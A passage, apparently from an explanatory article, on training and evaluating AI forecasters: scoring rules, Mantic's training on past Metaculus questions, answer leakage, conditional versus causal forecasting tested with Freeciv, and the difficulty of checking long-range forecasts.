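0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecast of 90% scores better if the event happens, but its expected penalty is 0.25. Overconfidence can therefore score well by luck on one question, but honest probabilities tend to score better over thousands. Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, trained an open model this way and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8.

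The method works only if the model has no access to the answer. Its training data may describe the event, or a search may return an article written later, and either would make the model look better at forecasting than it is. Questions about the same period also share causes, so the model may learn little more from a hundred questions settled by one oil crisis than from a few.

Forecasters can practise on past events because their predictions usually don't affect the outcome, whereas a founder's decision does. Records show what happened after a company entered a market, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. To choose well, the founder needs to predict what each option would cause, and accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems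 significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

An accurate answer to a conditional question can still mislead people about causes. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already weak, an opposition victory will predict a weak economy without causing it. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to separate causal from conditional forecasting. They can replay the game from a saved position with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real election.

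Long-range forecasts are harder to test. The Metaculus Cup covers events about four months ahead. A forecaster at Mantic believes people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. Ideally, researchers would train a model with no knowledge of recent decades and ask it to predict what happened in them. The same approach could test scientific judgement, for example by giving a model only what astronomers had written by 1600 and asking which theory to pursue. But much less text survives from earlier periods than current models need for training, and history contains few such choices between theories to learn from.
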